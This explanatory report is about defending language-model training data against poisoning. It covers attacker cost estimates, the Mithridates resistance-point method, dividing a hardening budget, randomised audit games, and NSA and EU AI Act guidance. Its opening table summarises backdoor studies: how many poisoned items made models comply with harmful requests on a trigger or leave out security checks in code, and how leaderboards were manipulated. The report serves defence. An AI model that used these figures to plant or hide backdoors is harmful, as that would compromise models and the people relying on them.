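| Purchased fine-tuning data | The supplier | Not measured | 400 of 800 examples | Model complies with 75% of harmful requests containing a trigger | Rewriting (31% remains). It may miss poison that needs no fixed wording |
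| Preference labels | Labellers, their employer or an intruder | Not measured | About 2,100 of 42,500 labels | Chatbot complies with harmful requests containing a trigger | A vote among models trained on separate labels. It misses backdoors from pretraining |
| User ratings | Any account holder | Little or nothing | 200 of 2,000 ratings | Model omits a security check in 60% of coding answers | Caps per account (untested). They miss people with many accounts |
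| Leaderboard votes | Any visitor | At most $440 with no login or limits | 696 votes | Second-ranked model moves to first | Login with limits per account. They miss hired voters |
| Answer key | Anyone who can edit it | A bribe or a break-in | 11 of 1,000 answers | Two models swap places | Marking questions again. It misses errors the checker shares |

The attack figures come from Carlini et al. (domains), Graf et al. and Souly et al. (comments), Hu et al. (the agent), Halloran and Bhatt (purchased data), Rando and Tramèr (preference labels), Hillel et al. (ratings), and Huang et al. (votes). Ghitu and Wicker tested the vote among models. The answer-key figures come from the invented 1,000-question test.

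Most of these attacks need between ten and a few thousand corrupted items, and many begin with access that anyone can get. Teaching an agent to write a command took far more poisoned data. Prices exist only for things sold openly, such as domains and accounts. None of these studies measured what it costs to bribe a labeller or break into a supplier, so the developer has to estimate the costs of some of the most damaging attacks.

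### Why the attacker's aim changes the priorities

An attacker needs a large amount of poison to make a model worse in general. Halder and colleagues found that general damage rises with the poison rate, so corrupting a source that supplies a tiny share of the data can do little general damage. For example, an attacker who replaced all the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in Olmo 3's pretraining data would change only 0.04% of the tokens.

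The same 0.04% is more than enough to plant a backdoor. It comes to about 2.4 billion tokens, over 5,000 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used to plant their gibberish backdoor. Once a source is big enough to hold the poison, its size hardly matters, and the attacker will choose whichever source is easiest to corrupt. A small source can even be the best target if it supplies most of the data on one subject.

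General damage also lowers scores on a trusted set, so a developer can often discover it after training, remove the corrupted data and retrain, although retraining a large model is expensive. Ordinary tests usually miss targeted poisoning, so the developer has to stop more of it before training.

A developer should therefore rank the sources separately for each of the attacker's possible aims. Against untargeted poisoning, the large sources come first, and a good trusted set may help more than extra protection for a small source. Against targeted poisoning, the first candidates are the sources that are easy to corrupt and those that supply most of the data on a sensitive subject.

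### Estimating an attacker's costs

A rough formula covers most of the cases:

Cost = F + (n ÷ r) × b

F is the fixed cost of getting access, n is the number of poisoned items that must reach training, r is the share of submitted items that survive filtering, and b is the price of submitting one item. For the comment campaign, F is close to zero and n ÷ r is about 6,300, which is the number of comments the attacker must submit. If a comment costs 5 cents (an invented price), the campaign costs about $315. Adding a filter with 90% recall would cut r to a tenth of its value and raise the cost to about $3,150.

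Hardening works best when it raises the part of the cost that the likely attacker has to pay. For an intruder at a labelling firm, that is mostly F, which is high, while changing another thousand labels costs almost nothing. Stronger passwords and restricted access would raise F, whereas a better filter or a higher n would add little to the intruder's costs unless it stopped the attack entirely.

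To estimate F, a developer can look up the prices of domains and accounts. It can also hire security testers to try to break in. If a team that charges $2,000 a day gets into the label database in three days, a skilled attacker could probably do it for about $6,000. If the team fails, the developer learns only that the cost is probably higher than what it paid the team.

To estimate n, the developer can plant harmless poison in trial runs, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest. For a leaderboard or a test, the developer can search for the smallest set of changes that alters the result. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) describes such a search for studies that estimate the effect of a treatment. The auditor lists plausible false records and limits how many could come from one person, one site or one network of sites, then looks for the combination that moves the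 estimate furthest, usually once in each direction. If a few records can move the estimate a long way, the result is fragile, but this is not evidence of tampering. The answer also depends on which records and limits the auditor chose, so repeating the search with others is worthwhile.

Harm is the hardest entry to estimate. A developer could multiply the number of people likely to encounter the planted behaviour by the damage to each. The result will be crude, but the developer only needs it to compare sources.

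### Mithridates

*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) offers a way to estimate n without knowing which backdoor an attacker will use. It measures a training process's resistance point, the poison rate at which a backdoor's success rate is about halfway between its lowest and highest values.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure it with a backdoor that is deliberately easy to learn. Its trigger is an artificial pattern covering 5% of each input, so the model needs very few examples to learn it. A realistic backdoor has a smaller or more complicated trigger and should need more examples. They argue that making the trigger even larger would be pointless, because an attacker who can alter that much of an input can fool an ordinary classifier without poisoning it.

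The method has four steps:

1. Find training settings that give good accuracy.
2. Train a series of models with more and more of the easy backdoor, and record the resistance point.
3. Search for settings that keep accuracy high but stop the model from learning the backdoor at twice that poison rate. The settings include the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of random error added to the labels.
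4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings.

The table gives the results for five datasets. The last two columns convert the reported percentages into numbers of examples.

| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy before and after | Poisoned examples at the resistance point, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 92.7% / 90.5% | 21 | 72 |
| CelebA (smiling faces) | 162,770 | 92.8% / 91.4% | 50 | 197 |
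| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 89.3% / 86.5% | 3 | 16 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,281,167 | 57.9% / 54.6% | 51 | 128 |
| RTE (pairs of sentences) | 2,490 | 70.2% / 68.9% | 10 | 39 |

On CIFAR-10, three poisoned pictures out of 50,000 were enough for the attack to work. The new settings made the models 2.5 to 5.3 times as resistant but reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 points. Before the change, the largest dataset was about 500 times the size of the smallest, but the number of poisoned examples needed varied only 17-fold. This loosely fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the tasks and models also differed.

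Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then tried four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10. These needed between 9 and 128 poisoned pictures under the original settings, so the three pictures needed for the easy backdoor were a lower limit for them. The new settings raised the range to between 33 and 388.

Accuracy falls quickly as the model is made more resistant. On CIFAR-10, making the model about nine times as resistant lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, and making it about a hundred times as resistant lowered it by 42.4. The resistant settings work partly by stopping the model from learning unusual examples, which can also make it less accurate on rare subjects. When the researchers cut the number of cat pictures in CIFAR-10 by 90%, to 500, these settings lowered the model's accuracy on cats. A language model might fail to learn obscure facts or rare languages for the same reason.

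The resistance point has other limits as a measure of safety. It is the poison rate at which a backdoor works about half as well as it can, but an attacker may be satisfied with one that works one time in ten. It does not cover untargeted poisoning or poisoning that instills a preference without a trigger. The researchers tested classifiers with at most 109 million parameters, and each measurement took 27 training runs. That is practical for many fine-tuning datasets but not for pretraining a large model. Testing a smaller model could make the process look safer than it is, since larger models learned Hu and colleagues' command backdoor more readily.

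Measuring a dataset's resistance point can still help set limits on contributors. If the resistance point is 39 examples and each person may submit three, an attacker needs 13 accounts to reach it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also suggest diluting untrusted data with data from reliable sources. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that dilution would do little against simple backdoors in language models, so limits on contributors are the better choice there.

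### Dividing a budget between sources

Suppose a developer buys preference labels from a crowdsourcing site, a labelling firm and an in-house team, and an attacker could plant the same backdoor through any of them. Corrupting the crowdsourcing site would cost the attacker $10,000, the firm $30,000 and the in-house team $80,000. Each $1,000 the developer spends on hardening adds $4,000 to the attacker's cost at the crowdsourcing site or the in-house team, and $2,000 at the firm. The developer has $20,000 to spend.

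The attacker will choose the source that is cheapest to corrupt, so the developer should make the cheapest attack as expensive as possible. The table compares some ways to divide the budget.

| Spending (site, firm, in-house) | Cost to corrupt the site | Cost to corrupt the firm | Cost to corrupt the in-house team | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 20 | 10 | 30 | 160 | 10 |
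| 20, 0, 0 | 90 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| 6.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 106.7 | 36.7 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 50 |

The best split comes from spending each dollar on whichever source is cheapest to attack at that point. The first 5 go to the crowdsourcing site, which raises the cost of attacking it to 30, the same as for the firm. After that, raising both attack costs by 1 takes 0.25 at the site and 0.5 at the firm, so the remaining 15 raises both by 20, to 50. The in-house team gets nothing, even though money spent there is twice as effective as money spent at the firm, because an attacker who can corrupt either of the other sources for 50 would not pay 80 to corrupt the team. Spending on the team would make sense only if the budget were larger than 42.5, the amount needed to raise the other two sources to 80.

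An equal split spends a third of the budget on a source that no sensible attacker would choose. An attack worth 45 to the attacker would yield a profit of 8.3 under the equal split but a loss under the best split.

The developer could also stop using the crowdsourcing site and spend all 20 on the firm. Corrupting the firm would then cost 70, so the cheapest attack would cost 70 instead of 50. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse the model would perform without the site's labels.

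When the harm differs between sources, the developer should compare the attacker's profit from each source instead of the cost of attacking it. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 through the site or the firm but 160 through the in-house team, which labels the most sensitive questions. Before any hardening, the attacker's profits are 90 through the site, 70 through the firm and 80 through the in-house team. The best split of the budget is now about 8.1 for the site, 6.3 for the firm and 5.6 for the in-house team, which reduces the attacker's profit to 57.5 through each. The split of 10, 10 and 0 would leave the attacker a profit of 80 through the in-house team.

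The first dollars spent on hardening often achieve more than later ones, as the growing loss of accuracy in the Mithridates tests suggests. The developer can still apply the rule in small steps and update the estimates after each one.

### Deciding what to audit

Some defenses can't cover every source at once. An expert who can check only one supplier's labels a week has to choose a supplier, and an attacker who can predict the choice will corrupt a different one. Game theorists model this problem as a Stackelberg security game. The defender first commits to a plan for using limited resources, which may be randomized. The attacker observes the plan and then chooses the best target, knowing how likely each target is to be protected but not what the defender will do on a particular day.

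Liu, Di and colleagues (2019), in *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets*, include the costs of acting in such a game, which many earlier models left out. In their model, the attacker's expected gain from attacking a target is:

Gain = R − αq(P + R) − C

R is the value of a successful attack, q is the probability that the defender protects the target, α is the chance that the protection works, P is the attacker's penalty when it does, and C is the cost of the attack.

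Suppose three labelling firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, supply a developer that can audit one of them each week. Corrupting a firm's labels is worth 10 to the attacker at Alder, 6 at Birch and 2 at Cedar, and the developer loses whatever the attacker gains. Assume for now that an audit always catches the corruption, and that the attacker has no costs and faces no penalty. If corrupting a firm's labels is worth R and the developer audits that firm with probability q, the attacker's expected gain is R × (1 − q).

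The developer should make Alder and Birch equally attractive, since otherwise it could move some audits to the better target. With a for Alder's audit probability and 1 − a for Birch's, this means:

10 × (1 − a) = 6 × a

The solution is a = 62.5%, which leaves 37.5% for Birch. The attacker's expected gain is then 3.75 at either firm. Cedar needs no audits because corrupting it gains the attacker only 2. The table compares this plan with others.

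| Plan | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Attacker's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always audit Alder | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6 |
| Equal chances | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6.67 |
| In proportion to value | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 4.44 |
| Best plan | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 3.75 |

Always auditing the most valuable firm fails because the attacker moves to Birch. Liu and colleagues criticize the common practice of protecting only the most valuable targets for the same reason. Cedar would need audits only if the developer could average more than about 1.47 audits a week, the level at which the attacker's gain at the other two firms would fall to 2.

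The plan works only if the weekly choice stays secret. If the attacker learned it in advance, it would corrupt Birch in the 62.5% of weeks when the developer audits Alder, and Alder in the rest. Its average gain would be 7.5, which is worse for the developer than always auditing Alder. The developer should pick the firm at random shortly before each audit and tell as few people as possible which one it picked.

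Audits also miss some corruption. If an audit catches it only 80% of the time, the best plan becomes 68.75% for Alder and 31.25% for Birch, and the attacker's gain rises to 4.5.

Penalties can help as much as better audits. If a caught attacker loses 5, for example because the firm forfeits a payment, the audit probabilities that minimise the attacker's best expected gain become 55.6%, 39.5% and 4.9%, and that gain falls from 3.75 to about 1.7. A penalty of 11 would make every attack unprofitable on average. A contract can impose such a penalty on a firm that stands to lose future work, but not on an anonymous intruder.

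### What breaks these rules

Both examples assume the attacker corrupts one source at a time. Suppose a backdoor needs 240 false labels and each supplier's checks raise an alarm only after 100. The attacker could place 80 with each of the three suppliers in the budget example without triggering an alarm. If that cost 4 at the crowdsourcing site, 8 at the firm and 15 at the in-house team, the attack would cost 27, although corrupting any one supplier costs at least 50. The developer would need to look for suspicious labels across all the suppliers together and include this combined attack in its list of possible attacks.

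A defence can also force the attacker to corrupt more than one source. If all three suppliers label the same items and the majority decides, the attacker has to corrupt two of them. Under the split of 10, 10 and 0, that would cost 100 instead of 50. Voting also changes the best split. Spending 17.5 on the crowdsourcing site and 2.5 on the firm raises the costs of corrupting them to 80 and 35, so the cheapest pair costs 115. The defender should therefore decide whether to use voting before dividing the budget.

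A contractor shared by several suppliers creates the opposite problem. Suppose the crowdsourcing site and the firm store their labels with the same contractor, and breaking into the contractor costs 15. Even after the developer has spent its budget raising the cost of breaking into each supplier to 50, the attacker can corrupt both the site and the firm for 15. The contractor therefore belongs on the list as a fourth source. If each unit spent on a source adds 5 to the cost of breaking into it, the developer can raise the cost of the cheapest attack to about 42.6 by spending 8.2 on the site, 6.3 on the firm and 5.5 on the contractor. The limits by person, site and network in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* suggest a practical way to draw up this list, because sources can share a weakness at any of these levels.

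Estimates of how much data an attacker must corrupt can also be badly wrong. A backdoor could require about 6,300 comments or about 210,000, depending on whether the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens determines success. *Mithridates* gives two resistance points for the same clothing dataset, 0.035% in a table and 0.27% in the text, a nearly eightfold difference.

Errors in estimating what it costs to corrupt a source matter most when that source gets no protection. Suppose corrupting the in-house team could cost anything from 40 to 120. If the true figure is 40, the cheapest attack under the split of 10, 10 and 0 costs 40. Planning for the low figure gives about 9.4 to the site, 8.8 to the firm and 1.9 to the in-house team. The cheapest attack then costs at least 47.5 wherever the true figure falls in that range. Compared with the original split, this plan makes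 the cheapest attack cost 2.5 less if the team really costs 80 to corrupt, but 7.5 more if it costs 40.

The ranking of targets can change with the attacker's aim. In the audit example, the values of 10, 6 and 2 might apply to an attacker who wants to lower the model's general quality, since Alder supplies the most labels. But if Cedar, the smallest firm, supplies nearly all the labels on medicines, an attacker who wants the model to recommend a particular drug might value Alder at 1, Birch at 2 and Cedar at 10. The original plan never audits Cedar, so this attacker would gain the full 10.

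A developer who doesn't know which of these attackers to expect can choose audit rates that limit the worse of the two results. Auditing Alder 45.5% of the time, Birch 9.1% and Cedar 45.5% keeps either attacker's expected gain to at most about 5.5. That is worse than the 3.75 against the first attacker but far better than the 10 against the second. But the calculation covers only the attacker aims the developer has thought of, and adding more aims spreads the audits more thinly.

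The developer's loss may also differ from the attacker's gain. If false labels from Alder were worth 10 to the attacker but did 40 of damage, the developer would lose an average of 15 from an attack on Alder under the original plan and 3.75 from an attack on Birch. The attacker would expect the same gain from either. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020) describes the usual convention that an attacker facing a tie picks the target that is better for the defender. A developer can make this choice more likely by moving a few audits from Birch to Alder, so that Birch becomes slightly more attractive.

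Real attackers do not always weigh their options. An attacker with a grudge against one company may ignore easier targets elsewhere, and an opportunist may use the first stolen password that works. Liu and colleagues account for this by modeling an attacker who usually chooses better targets but sometimes chooses poorly.

### Research on games and training data

No published study appears to have tested a Stackelberg security game for choosing which training sources to harden. The closest work is a proposal without experiments, *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026). It suggests using such games to audit preference labels, assign reviewers to different areas of model testing, and decide which model should handle which task.

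For preference labels, the defender would commit to a partly random auditing policy, and the attacker would choose which data to corrupt. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker would rarely know the whole policy, but people can often learn part of it, such as which labellers tend to get a second check. A policy that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand one who knows less.

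Kim and colleagues point out that the US Federal Air Marshals, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used security games to plan patrols, and they put the savings to the US government at more than $100 million. This shows that the method can work with real schedules and staff. But an airport has a known list of terminals, while a developer may not know which subject an attacker cares about or which suppliers share a contractor. Kim and colleagues name the payoffs as a main difficulty. To set them, the developer would need to estimate how much each corrupted item changes the model, even when labels are noisy, labellers collude and the data changes over time.

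Other papers apply game theory to different decisions about poisoning. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Samavi, 2019) proves that a game between a poisoner and a defender has no stable pair of fixed strategies, because one side can always do better by changing its own. Samavi therefore calculates a randomised defence and reports that it worked in an experiment. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), the defender decides only whether to switch on a defence, and the number of compromised participants is fixed. Neither game helps a developer decide whether to harden a labelling firm or a website.

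A developer could test random auditing on a small scale by dividing a fine-tuning dataset among several simulated suppliers and giving one team a fixed auditing budget. A second team would see the auditing policy and try to plant a harmless behaviour. Comparing random audits with equal and fixed ones would show whether random audits keep their theoretical advantage when estimates of cost and harm are inaccurate.

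### Official guidance

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025), its main guidance on this subject, with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance lists ten practices, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations. They include recording provenance, checking hashes, signing data and every later revision, controlling access, encrypting data and deleting it securely.

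These practices work best against an attacker who alters data after it is collected. Hashes and signatures do not help against a label or comment that was bad from the start. Encryption and secure deletion mainly keep data secret, so they help more against theft than against poisoning.

In the budget example, signing every label might make a break-in at the labelling firm much more expensive but leave the crowdsourcing site as cheap to corrupt as before. A developer could follow several of the ten practices at all three suppliers and still be open to an attack that costs 10. The list of practices is useful, but the developer still has to work out which attack each one makes more expensive.

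The NSA guidance also advises organisations to use authoritative sources where possible, to check datasets for malicious material before accepting them, and to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their data or model is free from known compromised data. A supplier unaware of a backdoor could honestly sign such a certificate, so it deserves less weight than an independent check. Relying on authoritative sources is realistic for a medical fine-tuning set but hardly realistic for pretraining, which depends mostly on web pages.

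The tenth practice is to assess risks regularly and use the assessments to "prioritize actions". The guidance refers readers to general risk-management frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency. The calculations above could form part of such an assessment, because they show how to divide money or audits given a list of risks.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, later guidance published by New Zealand's cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NZ), also leaves this choice to organisations, telling them to set priorities from their own risk assessments. Australia first issued these guidelines, and agencies from seven other countries signed a revised version in March 2026. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), the revision recommends quarantining and testing AI data before fully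 adopting it. Quarantine suits random audits because the developer can choose what to check after the supplier has delivered the data and can no longer change it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act makes part of this advice a legal duty, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. High-risk areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review.

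*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Under Article 15(5), companies must also, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the poisoning of training data and of pre-trained components, such as a downloaded model.

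This requirement goes further than guarding the data before training. A company that hardened its sources but could not detect or respond to poisoning might not meet it, so the company may have to reserve part of its budget for access logs, tests of the finished model and a plan for retraining. The law is less clear about insiders. A labeller with permission to submit labels is arguably not an unauthorised third party, but the sentence on data poisoning does not limit who the attacker may be.

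Article 15(5) requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a company need not protect every source equally and could spend nothing extra on one that is already expensive to corrupt. A written estimate of costs and harms would help the company explain that decision to a regulator. But the law gives no formula, and a regulator might reject an estimate that ignored targeted attacks or shared suppliers.

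These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For high-risk systems built into products, they start on 2 August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Companies are already collecting data that may train systems on sale after those dates, and if they don't record who supplied or changed that data, the record will be hard to reconstruct later.
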